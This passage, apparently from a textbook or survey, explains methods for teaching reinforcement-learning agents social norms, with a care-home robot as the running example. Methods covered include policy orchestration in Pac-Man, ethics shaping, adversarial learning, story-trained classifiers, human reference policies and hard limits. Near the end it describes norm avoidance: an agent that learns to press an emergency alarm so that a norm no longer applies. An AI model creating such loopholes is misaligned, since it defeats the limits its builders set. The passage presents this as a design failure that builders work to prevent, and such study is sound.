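Perhaps the people who bear the consequences should have the most say. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome, including donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and employees. They knew far more about food donations than a typical visitor to the Moral Machine knows about car crashes. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

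In the care home, this approach would give residents a larger role, since the robot enters their rooms and carries their meals. But a camera mostly records whoever moves around most. Suppose 20 staff appear in 900 recordings and 25 residents appear in 100. A learner that counts every recording equally gives the staff 90% of the influence, although they are 44% of the people recorded. Counting every person equally would correct this, but it would still leave out another 15 residents who never leave their beds, because there are no recordings of them.

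Larger datasets have similar gaps. Only people with internet access could use the Moral Machine website, and its country clusters leave out places with fewer than 100 respondents. Al Nahian and colleagues used a model that had learned norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. Their agent's norms therefore come from Western society at the time the comic was written.

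People may also be missing from the data because of the norm itself. If residents who use wheelchairs avoid a corridor because others won't make room for them, recordings from that corridor will show few conflicts. The builder would have to ask those residents why they stay away.

### Agreement and context

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. This approach does not require people to agree on everything. Residents with different ideas about good manners may still agree that a delivery robot should knock, wait and leave the tray where they can reach it. Negotiation also lets people give reasons, which a recording or a vote does not.

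It works less well when the parties have unequal power. Staff can refuse to work with the robot or switch it off, while a resident with dementia may be unable to attend the meeting. Someone would have to speak for that resident, and choosing that person again raises the question of whose norm governs.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo and colleagues emphasize that what is appropriate depends on the setting and on the role of the person acting. This suggests that a builder should not look for one norm to cover the whole home. A robot can chat in the lounge in the afternoon and keep quiet outside the bedrooms at night. Guo and colleagues' activation function is one way to represent such differences. Much apparent disagreement may disappear once the robot takes the setting into account, as it did in the two wings.

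Some disagreements will remain, because people with different norms also share rooms. If half the residents in a lounge want music and half want silence, knowing more about the setting won't determine the right volume. Demonstrations are still useful, since the builder can learn from them about a disagreement that nobody had mentioned. The residents can then take turns, set quiet hours or give one group a different room. A program could not have found any of these solutions by averaging their behavior.

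The robot also needs a default while people still disagree. If they can't agree on whether it should knock before entering a bedroom, it should probably knock. Those who think knocking is unnecessary lose a few seconds, but a resident can't get her privacy back if the robot walks in while she is undressing.

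## Switching between a reward-seeking policy and a norm policy

A robot that has learned to knock must still deliver lunch while it is hot, and the two requirements can conflict. Noothigattu and colleagues handle such conflicts by giving their agent one policy for doing its job and another for respecting a norm. A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy to use at each step. They described the design in 2018 and published a shorter account as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

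### Two policies and an orchestrator

The program learns the reward-seeking policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's own rewards. To learn the norm policy, it first applies inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations of the norm, then trains a policy on the resulting reward function.

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to find out which pays best without losing too much on the others. In the contextual version, before each pull, the gambler also sees information that may help predict which machine will pay. Here the machines are the two policies, and the information is a description of the agent's current situation.

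After each step, the orchestrator receives this payoff:

payoff = λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)]

The task reward for the step is r_R, and r_C is the reward for the same step under the reward function learned from the demonstrations. The state the agent reaches after the step is s′, and γ is the discount factor. V_R(s′) is the task reward the agent can expect from s′ onward if the reward-seeking policy stays in control, and V_C(s′) is the learned reward it can expect if the norm policy stays in control. Without these two value terms, the orchestrator would not account for anything that happens after the current step.

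The user chooses the trade-off weight, λ, from 0 (only the task reward counts) to 1 (only the learned reward counts). Suppose a step earns 10 from the task and −40 from the learned reward, and no later rewards follow. With λ = 0.1, the payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the step is worthwhile. With λ = 0.3, the payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the step is not worthwhile.

The orchestrator observes only the payoff of the policy it used, so it has to try both, which it does by Thompson sampling. For each policy, it keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on the situation and of how uncertain that estimate is. At every step, it randomly samples a predicted payoff for each policy, with more variation when the estimate is less certain. It uses the policy with the higher sample, then updates the estimate for that policy. A policy that has been used only a few times will sometimes get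 a high sample and be tried again. As the orchestrator collects more data, the samples vary less and it uses the worse policy less often.

### The Pac-Man test

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and eats dots while avoiding ghosts. Eating either of the two capsules in the maze makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues chose not eating ghosts as the norm, which the agent had to learn from 100 demonstrations.

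Those demonstrations came from a trained program, not from people. The researchers had trained it on the game's ordinary rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, they made it choose a random move 3% of the time. People's errors are probably harder to handle, because they are often habits rather than random slips.

Inverse reinforcement learning produced one weight for each of four events. Since the method does not fix the overall size of a reward, the researchers rescaled the weights to make them about as large in total as the game's own rewards. The last column shows the rescaled weights.

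| Event | Reward in the game | Learned weight, in thousandths | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +55.07 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −970.59 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 | −225 |

The program clearly learned that eating ghosts was bad, but its task was much easier because it had only four features to consider, and one of them was the number of ghosts eaten. The exact weights also aren't very reliable. When the researchers ran the same method on 100 games by the reward-seeking policy, it valued eating a ghost twice as much as winning, whereas in the real game a ghost is worth two fifths as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the two sets of weights lead to almost the same play, which is another case of reward ambiguity.

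Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points. The norm policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was about 1,370.

The researchers then trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of several values of λ and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate a lot of ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none from 0.22 upward.

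At moderate values above the jump, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, the norm policy while any ghost was scared, and then the reward-seeking policy again. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only when the ghosts are edible. The researchers didn't program this switching, but they made it easy to learn, since the orchestrator's only input apart from a constant was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. A care robot's orchestrator would need similar information about when a norm is at stake, such as whether anyone is in the bathroom.

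Switching could also add at most about 100 points in this test without violating the norm, because the norm policy already scored that close to the ghost-free maximum. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that people may be good at showing what not to do even if they are bad at scoring points, and that demonstrations may be too dangerous or costly to collect in some situations. Switching would matter more in those cases, but the demonstrator in this test played well everywhere.

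### Why the behavior jumps

Noothigattu and colleagues explain that above the threshold, eating ghosts is no longer worth the points. They do not calculate where the threshold should be, but the rescaled weights allow a rough estimate of one's own. Looking only one step ahead, eating a ghost brings 200 from the task and −930 from the learned reward. The two cancel out when:

200(1 − λ) = 930λ, so λ = 200/1,130 ≈ 0.18

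The estimate also suggests that the change is so sudden because every ghost is worth the same and carries the same penalty, so they all stop being worth eating at about the same value of λ. In a care home, some shortcuts save more time than others, so a robot would probably give them up one by one as λ rose.

The observed threshold is somewhat higher than 0.18, and the value terms are one possible reason. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a scared ghost stands still two steps away. The discounted V_R is 180 if Pac-Man moves closer, because the reward-seeking policy would eat the ghost on the next step, and 146 if Pac-Man moves away. V_C is about the same either way, because the norm policy would leave the ghost alone. Approaching the ghost therefore looks better at any λ below 1, and the penalty appears only when Pac-Man eats it.

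The value terms have the opposite effect on that last step. Backing off is still worth 162 in task reward because the reward-seeking policy could return and eat the ghost later, so eating it now gains only 38 more. Adding up these advantages over a whole chase gives a break-even point of 0.14 for a five-step chase and 0.21 for a ten-step one. The value terms can therefore move the threshold in either direction, and long chases could account for the observed value.

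Another possible explanation is that the program applied λ to the learned reward but left the task reward at full weight. The one-step estimate would then be 200/930, or 0.215, which is exactly where the jump begins. The published formula weights both rewards, so this may be a coincidence.

The value of λ means little without the scale of the learned weights. Halving those weights would have moved the one-step break-even point from 0.18 to 0.30. A builder who then set λ to 0.2, expecting the norm to have a modest but real influence, would have got an agent that ate as many ghosts as it could. The only safe way to choose λ is to test the agent at many values. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a program might learn it from demonstrations instead.

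A deeper problem is that each value term is calculated as if its own policy will stay in control. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this "egocentric" planning and show that it overvalues situations where the policies disagree. For example, suppose an agent can reach either of two goals worth 10 each, but reaching one ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step appears to be worth 9 + 9 = 18, because each goal's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that goal next. Going to either goal is worth only 10, so the agent waits forever.

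Laroche and colleagues studied agents that choose an action by adding up values, whereas the Pac-Man agent switches between policies. The Pac-Man agent did not get stuck, but its payoff formula makes the same false assumption. Laroche and colleagues' remedy is to estimate each kind of reward under the policy that the combined agent actually follows.

### When the norm policy takes over too late

Switching can also fail at the moment when one policy hands control to the other. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) wrote the same norm, which they call "vegan Pac-Man," as an explicit rule for a supervisor, a program that removes forbidden moves before the trained agent chooses one. Over 1,000 games, their agent ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, won 91.2% of the time and scored 1,217 on average. These results are close to the norm policy's, although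 the agents in the two experiments were trained differently. When somebody can state the norm, a rule seems to work about as well as 100 demonstrations.

Even this agent occasionally ate a ghost. Sometimes Pac-Man and a ghost reached a capsule from different directions, and Pac-Man ate the capsule and then the ghost. Sometimes two scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man between them. Alcaraz notes that, more generally, an agent under such a supervisor may choose a permitted action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

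The orchestrated agent is vulnerable when it switches policies, because the reward-seeking policy is in control until Pac-Man eats a capsule. That policy has learned to earn points from ghosts, so it is likely to eat the capsule when they are close. The norm policy then takes over with ghosts on all sides. Similarly, a care robot might race down an empty corridor under its reward-seeking policy. If two residents step out of a room, the norm policy may be unable to stop the robot in time.

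The V_C term should help, since it is lower in states where even the norm policy would do poorly. But the orchestrator can use this only if its inputs distinguish those states beforehand. In the Pac-Man test they did not, because they included no information about ghosts that were not yet scared. The care robot's orchestrator would need information about doors and blind corners as well as people already in view.

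### Combining data, rewards or policies

Noothigattu and colleagues considered two other ways to combine the task with the norm. A designer could mix demonstrations from the reward-seeking policy with demonstrations of the norm, then use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward for all of them. Alternatively, the designer could add a reward learned from the norm demonstrations alone to the task reward and train one policy on the sum. Both methods need a parameter like λ to set the balance.

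They chose to combine policies so that an observer can see which one is acting at each moment. They did not claim that this approach scores better than the alternatives, and they reported no test of those alternatives.

Policies can also be blended instead of taking turns. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, did this in text-based games where players can lie, steal and kill. They trained an agent on points alone, and separately trained classifiers to recognize unethical actions from human labels. When the agent played, its probability of taking each action was a weighted average:

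P(action) = (1 − α) × P(action | trained agent) + α × P(action | classifier)

The results below come from ten games. In each run, the classifier targeted one kind of violation, and the last column counts violations of all kinds.

| α | Share of available points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% | 162 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 95 |

A designer can adjust α without retraining the agent, which is convenient if different users want different norms. But at α = 0.5 the agent lost almost half its points and still committed as many violations as random play. At α = 1 it scored no better than random play, because the classifier contained no information about how to win.

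*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates another limitation of averaging. Suppose a reward-seeking policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while a norm policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People in such situations often choose the middle option as a compromise. But every weighted average of the two policies gives it a probability of 1/3, so at least one of the other two actions is always at least as likely.

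Glazier and colleagues tried an orchestrator based on a psychological model of choice. It switches at random between weighing the task and weighing the norm, adds up how well each action compares with the others, and takes the action with the highest total. On 100 simulated grids, it reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than averaging did. A program supplied the demonstrations here too, so it is still unclear whether the orchestrator makes trade-offs as people do.

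### What an observer can see

The orchestrator provides only limited transparency. A reader could tell from a log of the Pac-Man game that the norm policy was in control when Pac-Man turned left, but not whether Pac-Man turned to avoid a ghost or to reach a dot, since the learned reward covers both. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies themselves may not be directly interpretable.

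An alternative is to keep the different kinds of reward separate and show how much of each the agent expects from each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this reward decomposition. For the care robot, the display might look like this:

| Action | Expected delivery reward | Expected penalty for interrupting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 10 | −5 | 5 |
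| Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Anyone can see from this that the robot took the detour because of the conversation, even though going straight would have been faster.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such displays on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its next move. Some saw bars for six kinds of reward, some saw maps of what the agent focused on, some saw both and some saw neither. Afterward, the participants described how the agent made decisions.

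People who had seen the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who hadn't. However, when each group was compared with the one that saw neither display, only the group that saw both did significantly better. The bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent, which predicted that it would lose points for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all had seen the bars.

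This weakens the case for combining policies, because a designer who combines rewards can keep the parts separate and give a fuller explanation. But the two methods are compatible, since an orchestrator could report which policy is acting and also show the rewards behind that policy's choice. Neither would show whether the learned penalties are right.

### What would make a norm policy moral?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that calling an agent's behavior moral is justified only if the agent has a reward function that represents morality separately from its other goals. On their account, a policy is morally right if it scores highest on that function.

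The Pac-Man agent falls short of this standard. Its learned reward penalizes eating ghosts but also rewards eating dots and winning, so the norm policy is good at a mixture of respecting the norm and playing the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling its behavior moral or immoral. They note that Noothigattu and colleagues never call it the "moral policy," but seem to imply that it is one.

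They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward and ranks the values in a fixed order. But they object to the fixed order, because a value's importance depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise can sometimes matter more than another person's welfare.

Some mixing is useful, since a policy trained only to avoid eating ghosts could satisfy the norm by hiding in a corner. The norm policy has to perform the task reasonably well whenever it is in control. Mujtaba and colleagues' agent could not do this, and it played no better than chance when the classifier had full control.

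The best answer to the objection about mixing is to learn the norm as a separate penalty and train the norm policy on the task reward minus that penalty. Subtracting the Pac-Man agent's learned reward from the game's reward would not isolate this penalty. It would give a penalty of 1,130 for eating a ghost, but also one of 447 for winning, because the learned reward for winning is too low.

Glazier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, avoid this by keeping the known task reward fixed while the program learns. The program then has to learn only the penalties that explain how the demonstrations differ from what the task reward alone would produce, and those penalties are on the same scale as the task reward. On simulated grids with penalties of 50, the method made fewer errors when given more demonstrations, and it rarely found a constraint where there was none. However,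 someone must know the demonstrators' task reward, which is harder to specify in a care home than in a game.

A separate penalty would show what the norm policy adds to the task, but it would not make the norm good. In the Pac-Man test, the researchers chose the norm themselves and counted how often the agent broke it. That is a fair test of compliance, and Knoks and Slavkovik accept that a stipulated set of norms gives a clear criterion for judging behavior. But a robot that had learned to serve Roma residents last could pass the same kind of test by following that norm consistently.

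## Other ways to combine rewards with learned norms

The Pac-Man orchestrator learned its norm from a demonstrator that was also good at the game, but many builders will not have such a demonstrator. For example, a care home may have weeks of video of people walking its corridors, but none of anyone delivering forty lunches on a deadline. Researchers have tried using such everyday behavior, and even children's stories, to teach norms to an agent that learns its job separately.

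### Rewarding what people usually do

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do. A shopping robot could then learn its manners from people wandering around any shopping district. Their method, "ethics shaping," adds one of the following to the task reward after each action:

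- a penalty of c₁ × D, if people almost never take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are
- a bonus of c₂ × D, if people nearly always take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are
- nothing in all other cases

The designer chooses the weights c₁ and c₂ and decides what counts as "almost never" and "nearly always." D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities in a state are from people's:

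D = Σ p_agent(a) × ln[p_agent(a) / p_people(a)]

The sum runs over all the actions available in that state, and D is zero when the agent and people behave identically.

Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks.

| Task | What the task reward covers | What it leaves out | Result of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | Crossing a room quickly to reach some milk | Avoiding 11 quiet babies and comforting 5 crying ones | The agent did better on both and learned about as fast |
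| Driving and Avoiding | Avoiding collisions and driving straight | Avoiding injured cats | The car hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions |
| Driving and Rescuing | Avoiding collisions and driving straight | Picking up elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic | The car rescued far more people but earned slightly less task reward |

In the first task, the agent comforted more babies than its demonstrators did. The demonstrators wandered at random and comforted a baby only if they came across one, whereas the agent planned its route around the bonuses. The agent could also be considerate without going far out of its way, because there were 48,620 equally short routes to the milk.

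Wu and Lin generated all the "human" behavior with programs that followed ethical rules most of the time, so their experiments did not test whether most human behavior is ethical.

That assumption matters a great deal because of how the method estimates p_people. It treats each recorded choice as a vote for the one right action. At Wu and Lin's confidence level of 0.95, each extra vote multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If six nurses walk around a conversation and four cut through it, the detour is two votes ahead, so the odds in its favor are 19² = 361 to 1. The program therefore estimates the chance that people cut through at under 0.3%, and would penalize the robot for something that four nurses in ten do. With the eighty speeding drivers from earlier, the program would assign a probability of almost 1 to speeding being right and would give a law-abiding car a bonus for speeding.

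The penalty also shrinks as the agent improves. With c₁ = 1, the robot loses 2.9 points for cutting through if it does so 60% of the time, but only 0.27 points if it does so 10% of the time. If cutting through gains 1 point, the penalty outweighs the gain only while the robot cuts through more than about 27% of the time. Raising c₁ to 10 lowers that threshold to about 5%.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) object that counting actions is likely to produce many false constraints. For instance, ethics shaping could penalize picking up a stranger's litter because it is rare. They also object that the designer has to set all the thresholds and weights by hand.

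Wu and Lin also respond to Arnold and colleagues' point that some norms depend on earlier events. They suggest keeping only the most recent recordings for each state. That would help when a norm changes over the years, but not when a care robot has to remember whether a patient consented a minute ago, because the state would still not include that information.

### Learning to tell people from the agent

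Counting works only if the same situation keeps coming up, and on video it seldom does. A designer could describe situations by a few features instead, but would then have to know which features matter. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoids both requirements with adversarial learning, in which two neural networks train against each other. One of them, the discriminator, looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability, D, that the action came from a human demonstration and not from the agent. The other network is the agent's policy, which earns reward for actions that look human as well as for doing its job:

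reward = λ × ln[D / (1 − D)] + (1 − λ) × task reward

If the discriminator gives an 80% chance that a person took the action, the first term is λ × ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39λ. At 20% it is −1.39λ, and at 50% it is zero. As the agent becomes more like the demonstrators, the discriminator must detect subtler differences.

Peschl tried this in a simulated warehouse fire. The agent's job was to spend as much time as possible on one square, which could stand for calling the fire department or putting out the fire. Lost workers wandered the building, and the agent could save them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. The task reward did not depend on the workers. Peschl supplied ten demonstrations in which people mostly tried to reach the workers and neglected the square. The agent received the whole grid as a table of numbers, with no features chosen in advance. After a million steps of training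 with λ = 0.1, it both saved workers and spent time on its square.

The method used only ten demonstrations, and the demonstrators did not have to be good at the agent's job. But the discriminator can use any difference between people and the agent, even one unrelated to norms. People in these demonstrations neglected the square, so standing on it helped identify the agent, which could then lose reward for doing its job. A low λ limits this loss. In a care home, the discriminator might likewise distinguish robots from nurses because only the nurses stop to chat.

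The builder also can't read the learned norm, because it is spread across the weights of a neural network. The method doesn't allow for demonstrators who disagree, so Peschl and colleagues' later program, MORAL, learns a separate reward from each demonstrator.

### Learning norms from stories

Some norms are easier to find in writing than on video. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on 1,387 sentences from the comic *Goofus & Gallant*, labeling whatever Gallant did as acceptable and whatever Goofus did as unacceptable. They replaced the names with pronouns so that the classifiers could not rely on them. The best classifier, based on the early language model BERT, labeled 90.8% of unseen sentences correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the comic's labels 81.8% of the time.

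The classifiers did less well on other kinds of writing. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto*, a 1920s collection of plot ideas, and 73.1% on summaries of science fiction stories. The error rates reported by Frazier and colleagues imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. For science fiction that share was about 63%, so the classifier did better than such a program. With some extra training on each collection, accuracy rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on the science fiction summaries.

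The new labels may also have measured something different. Frazier and colleagues asked the labelers to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context, which is closer to asking what people do than what they approve of. The researchers then discarded sentences on which the labelers disagreed, which removed many of the hard cases.

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery and can do so faster by beating an informant and shooting the robber. In another, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and misses the chance to earn some of them by stopping to help someone. In the third, set on a playground, an agent can complete the task without behaving badly.

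The researchers tried two ways of using the classifier's scores. The first multiplied the task reward by a score for how acceptable the action was. This worked for the superhero, who nearly always took the longer, peaceful route and still earned full marks. But the clerk hardly helped anyone, because helping earns no points and multiplying zero by any score still gives zero.

The second method left the reward alone and adjusted the agent's choices. The trained agent gives each action a number, and the program multiplies it by the classifier's acceptability score before choosing. This clerk helped people far more often, but earned only about 40% of the best score. The published formula can also favor less acceptable actions when the agent's numbers are negative. If two actions both have −1, and their acceptability scores are 2 and 0.5, the products are −2 and −0.5, and the agent takes the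 less acceptable action 82% of the time.

The classifier also made odd mistakes. On average, it rated "make fun of others" as more acceptable than unacceptable (0.32 against 0.20) and "go south" as less acceptable than unacceptable (0.28 against 0.37). The wording of the action descriptions also affected the agent's behavior. Al Nahian and colleagues had people write three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero went back to a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

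A builder today would use a newer language model, since Strimling and colleagues found that such models closely predict people's judgments of everyday behavior. A better classifier would probably not flag going south, but the clerk would still gain nothing by helping.

### A pull toward human behavior

Ethics shaping reacts only to actions that people almost never or nearly always take. A simpler approach is to penalize every departure from a human reference policy, which is a model of how people act, usually trained to copy recordings of them. If h(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and r(a) is the reward the agent can expect from it, the agent's policy π should maximize:

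Σ π(a)r(a) − β × Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / h(a)]

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the divergence from human behavior. The number β sets the strength of the pull toward people. (In the earlier model of imperfect demonstrators, a larger β made choices depend more on reward. Here it makes them depend less.)

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that r(a) − β ln[π(a)/h(a)] must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives:

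π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

So the agent starts from what people do and multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose that people in a corridor act rudely 5% of the time, and that rudeness gains the robot 1 point. At β = 1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.72, and the robot is rude with probability:

0.05 × 2.72 / (0.05 × 2.72 + 0.95) ≈ 12.5%

| β | Factor for the rude action | How often the robot is rude |
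|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

This method rules out only actions that people never take. If people take an action once in a million times and it gains 1 point, the agent will take it 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. In practice the method may rule out nothing, because a neural network trained to copy people usually gives every action a nonzero probability.

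To keep the odds of rudeness from more than doubling, a designer can use the formula to set β to at least 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, for every point that rudeness could gain. But the same pull limits harmless improvements. If people use a quicker route to the kitchen only 5% of the time, out of habit, and it gains 1 point, the robot will take it as often as it is rude. No value of β can make the robot treat the two differently, because the reference policy reflects only how often people do something, not whether anyone minds.

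*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) tested this kind of penalty in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe but need each other's help. The study used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. The penalty was added to a program that searches for good moves. The resulting program predicted people's moves as accurately as one that only imitated them, and played much better.

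Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then used the penalty during self-play, in which copies of an agent learn by playing each other. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14% in a seven-player game.

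| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Playing against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The poor result for DORA is more informative, because an earlier agent of the same design was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where players don't need to cooperate. Starting from human play was not enough either, since another self-play agent first imitated people and its moves still drifted away from theirs as it trained.

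Diplodocus is weaker evidence that the penalty can restrain an agent. The agent assumed that the other players stayed fairly close to human habits, but its own penalty for departing from them was tiny. After the first turn, Bakhtin and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the moves it actually played. At that setting, the formula above multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰⁰ if the move adds one percentage point to the expected score. They used 0.01 on the first turn so that the agent would open the game more as people do. So Diplodocus succeeded mainly by predicting people well and then playing to win. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. However, the tournament did not measure whether people found its conduct acceptable.

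Researchers have since used the same kind of penalty to train driving agents, which have to fit in with other drivers without copying their crashes.

### Learning how people make the trade-off

With all of these methods, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the norm relative to the reward. People often make such decisions, for example when they speed to get someone to a hospital, so another option is to learn the weight from their choices.

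Penalties are easiest to learn from demonstrations that show what people will give up to respect a norm. In Glazier and colleagues' simulated grids, demonstrators lost 4 points for each step up, down or sideways and 50 for each violation, so one who planned well would break a rule only to save at least 13 such steps. Their program inferred the penalties from 100 demonstrations, though it could easily miss one in a part of the grid that nobody had a reason to visit.

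The penalties also carried over to new grids. Glazier and colleagues had the program learn from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal and the penalized squares. On 50 new grids, a program that kept its old penalties learned faster and earned more than one that started from nothing. The old penalties still helped because some applied to colors and types of movement, not just to particular squares.

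The program can also turn each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden. A designer can then set a cutoff above which the prohibition becomes a hard constraint. A cutoff of 60% worked best in the paper's tests. These probabilities are better read as scores than as real probabilities, because the formula gives 27% even when the penalty is zero.

This program adds up penalties more neatly than people do. Glazier and colleagues took their orchestrator from psychology to get closer to how people decide, and they illustrate the underlying theory with a student choosing lunch.

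| Option | Taste | Health | Change while thinking about taste | Change while thinking about health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | +3 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 | +3.5 | −3 |
| Pasta | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

At every moment the student thinks about either taste or health, and each option's total changes by its rating on that attribute minus the average rating of the other two. Older changes gradually fade. When time runs out, the student chooses the option with the highest total. If the student thinks about taste 55% of the time, the burrito has an advantage, but a run of thoughts about health can still lead the student to choose the salad. For a robot, the task and the norm replace taste and health.

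In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues compared this orchestrator with people recruited through an online marketplace to make the same kind of decisions on a grid. Its routes resembled people's much more closely than those of an orchestrator that took a weighted average of the two policies. This is better evidence than the earlier tests with simulated demonstrators. But penalized squares on a grid are very different from social norms, because stepping on a square doesn't offend anyone.

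An agent that makes trade-offs as people do will also make their mistakes, and it may respect a norm on one trip and break it on the next without being able to explain why. Loreggia and colleagues want machines to predict when a person is about to make an unethical choice and warn them, which avoids this problem. A care robot could use the same model to predict that a hurried nurse will walk between people who are talking, without doing so itself.

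### When a soft pull is not enough

With every method so far, the agent will break a norm if the task reward is large enough or if the people it learns from behave badly. That is acceptable for a norm like keeping to one side of a corridor, but not for the rule against giving a resident someone else's medicine, even if tired staff occasionally make that mistake.

For such cases the builder can add a hard limit. With a human reference policy, the only extra step is to set the probability of each forbidden action to zero before applying the formula. No reward can then make the agent take that action. The pull toward human behavior still shapes the agent's choice among the remaining actions, so the two methods work well together.

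A hard limit needs an explicit rule, and rules need exceptions. Alcaraz proposes a supervisor that decides whether a norm applies in the current situation by weighing arguments for and against it, while the agent learns its task by reinforcement. But an agent can exploit exceptions. Suppose a robot may enter an occupied bathroom only when the emergency alarm is ringing. If the robot can reach the alarm button, it may learn to press it. Alcaraz's work on norm avoidance includes cases like this, in which the agent itself creates the condition that cancels the norm. The builder can forbid the robot to touch the button, but only if they anticipate the problem.

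| Method | What the builder must supply | How it tends to fail | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Recordings of everyday behavior, two thresholds and two weights | It penalizes rare kindness and rewards common misconduct | The same situations recur and nearly everyone behaves well in them |
| Adversarial learning | Demonstrations that respect the norm, and a trade-off weight | It penalizes any difference between people and the agent | Nobody can list the features that matter |
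| Text classifier | Labeled examples in words, and a description of each action | Its verdict changes with the wording | Actions are easy to describe |
| Human reference policy | A model of how people act, and the strength of the pull | A large enough reward overrides it | The agent has to fit in with people and a single lapse does little harm |
| Learned trade-off | Choices people made when the task and the norm conflicted | It reproduces people's lapses | People bend the norm for good reasons, or the aim is to predict them |
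| Switching between policies | A policy for the task, a policy for the norm, and signs of when the norm is at stake | The norm policy takes over too late | The norm matters only in situations the agent can recognize early |
| Hard limit | An explicit rule and a reliable way to detect violations | It may leave no permitted action, or the agent may create an exception | One violation could do serious harm, people often commit it themselves, or nobody can cap what the agent might gain from it |

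## Learning how to drive among human drivers

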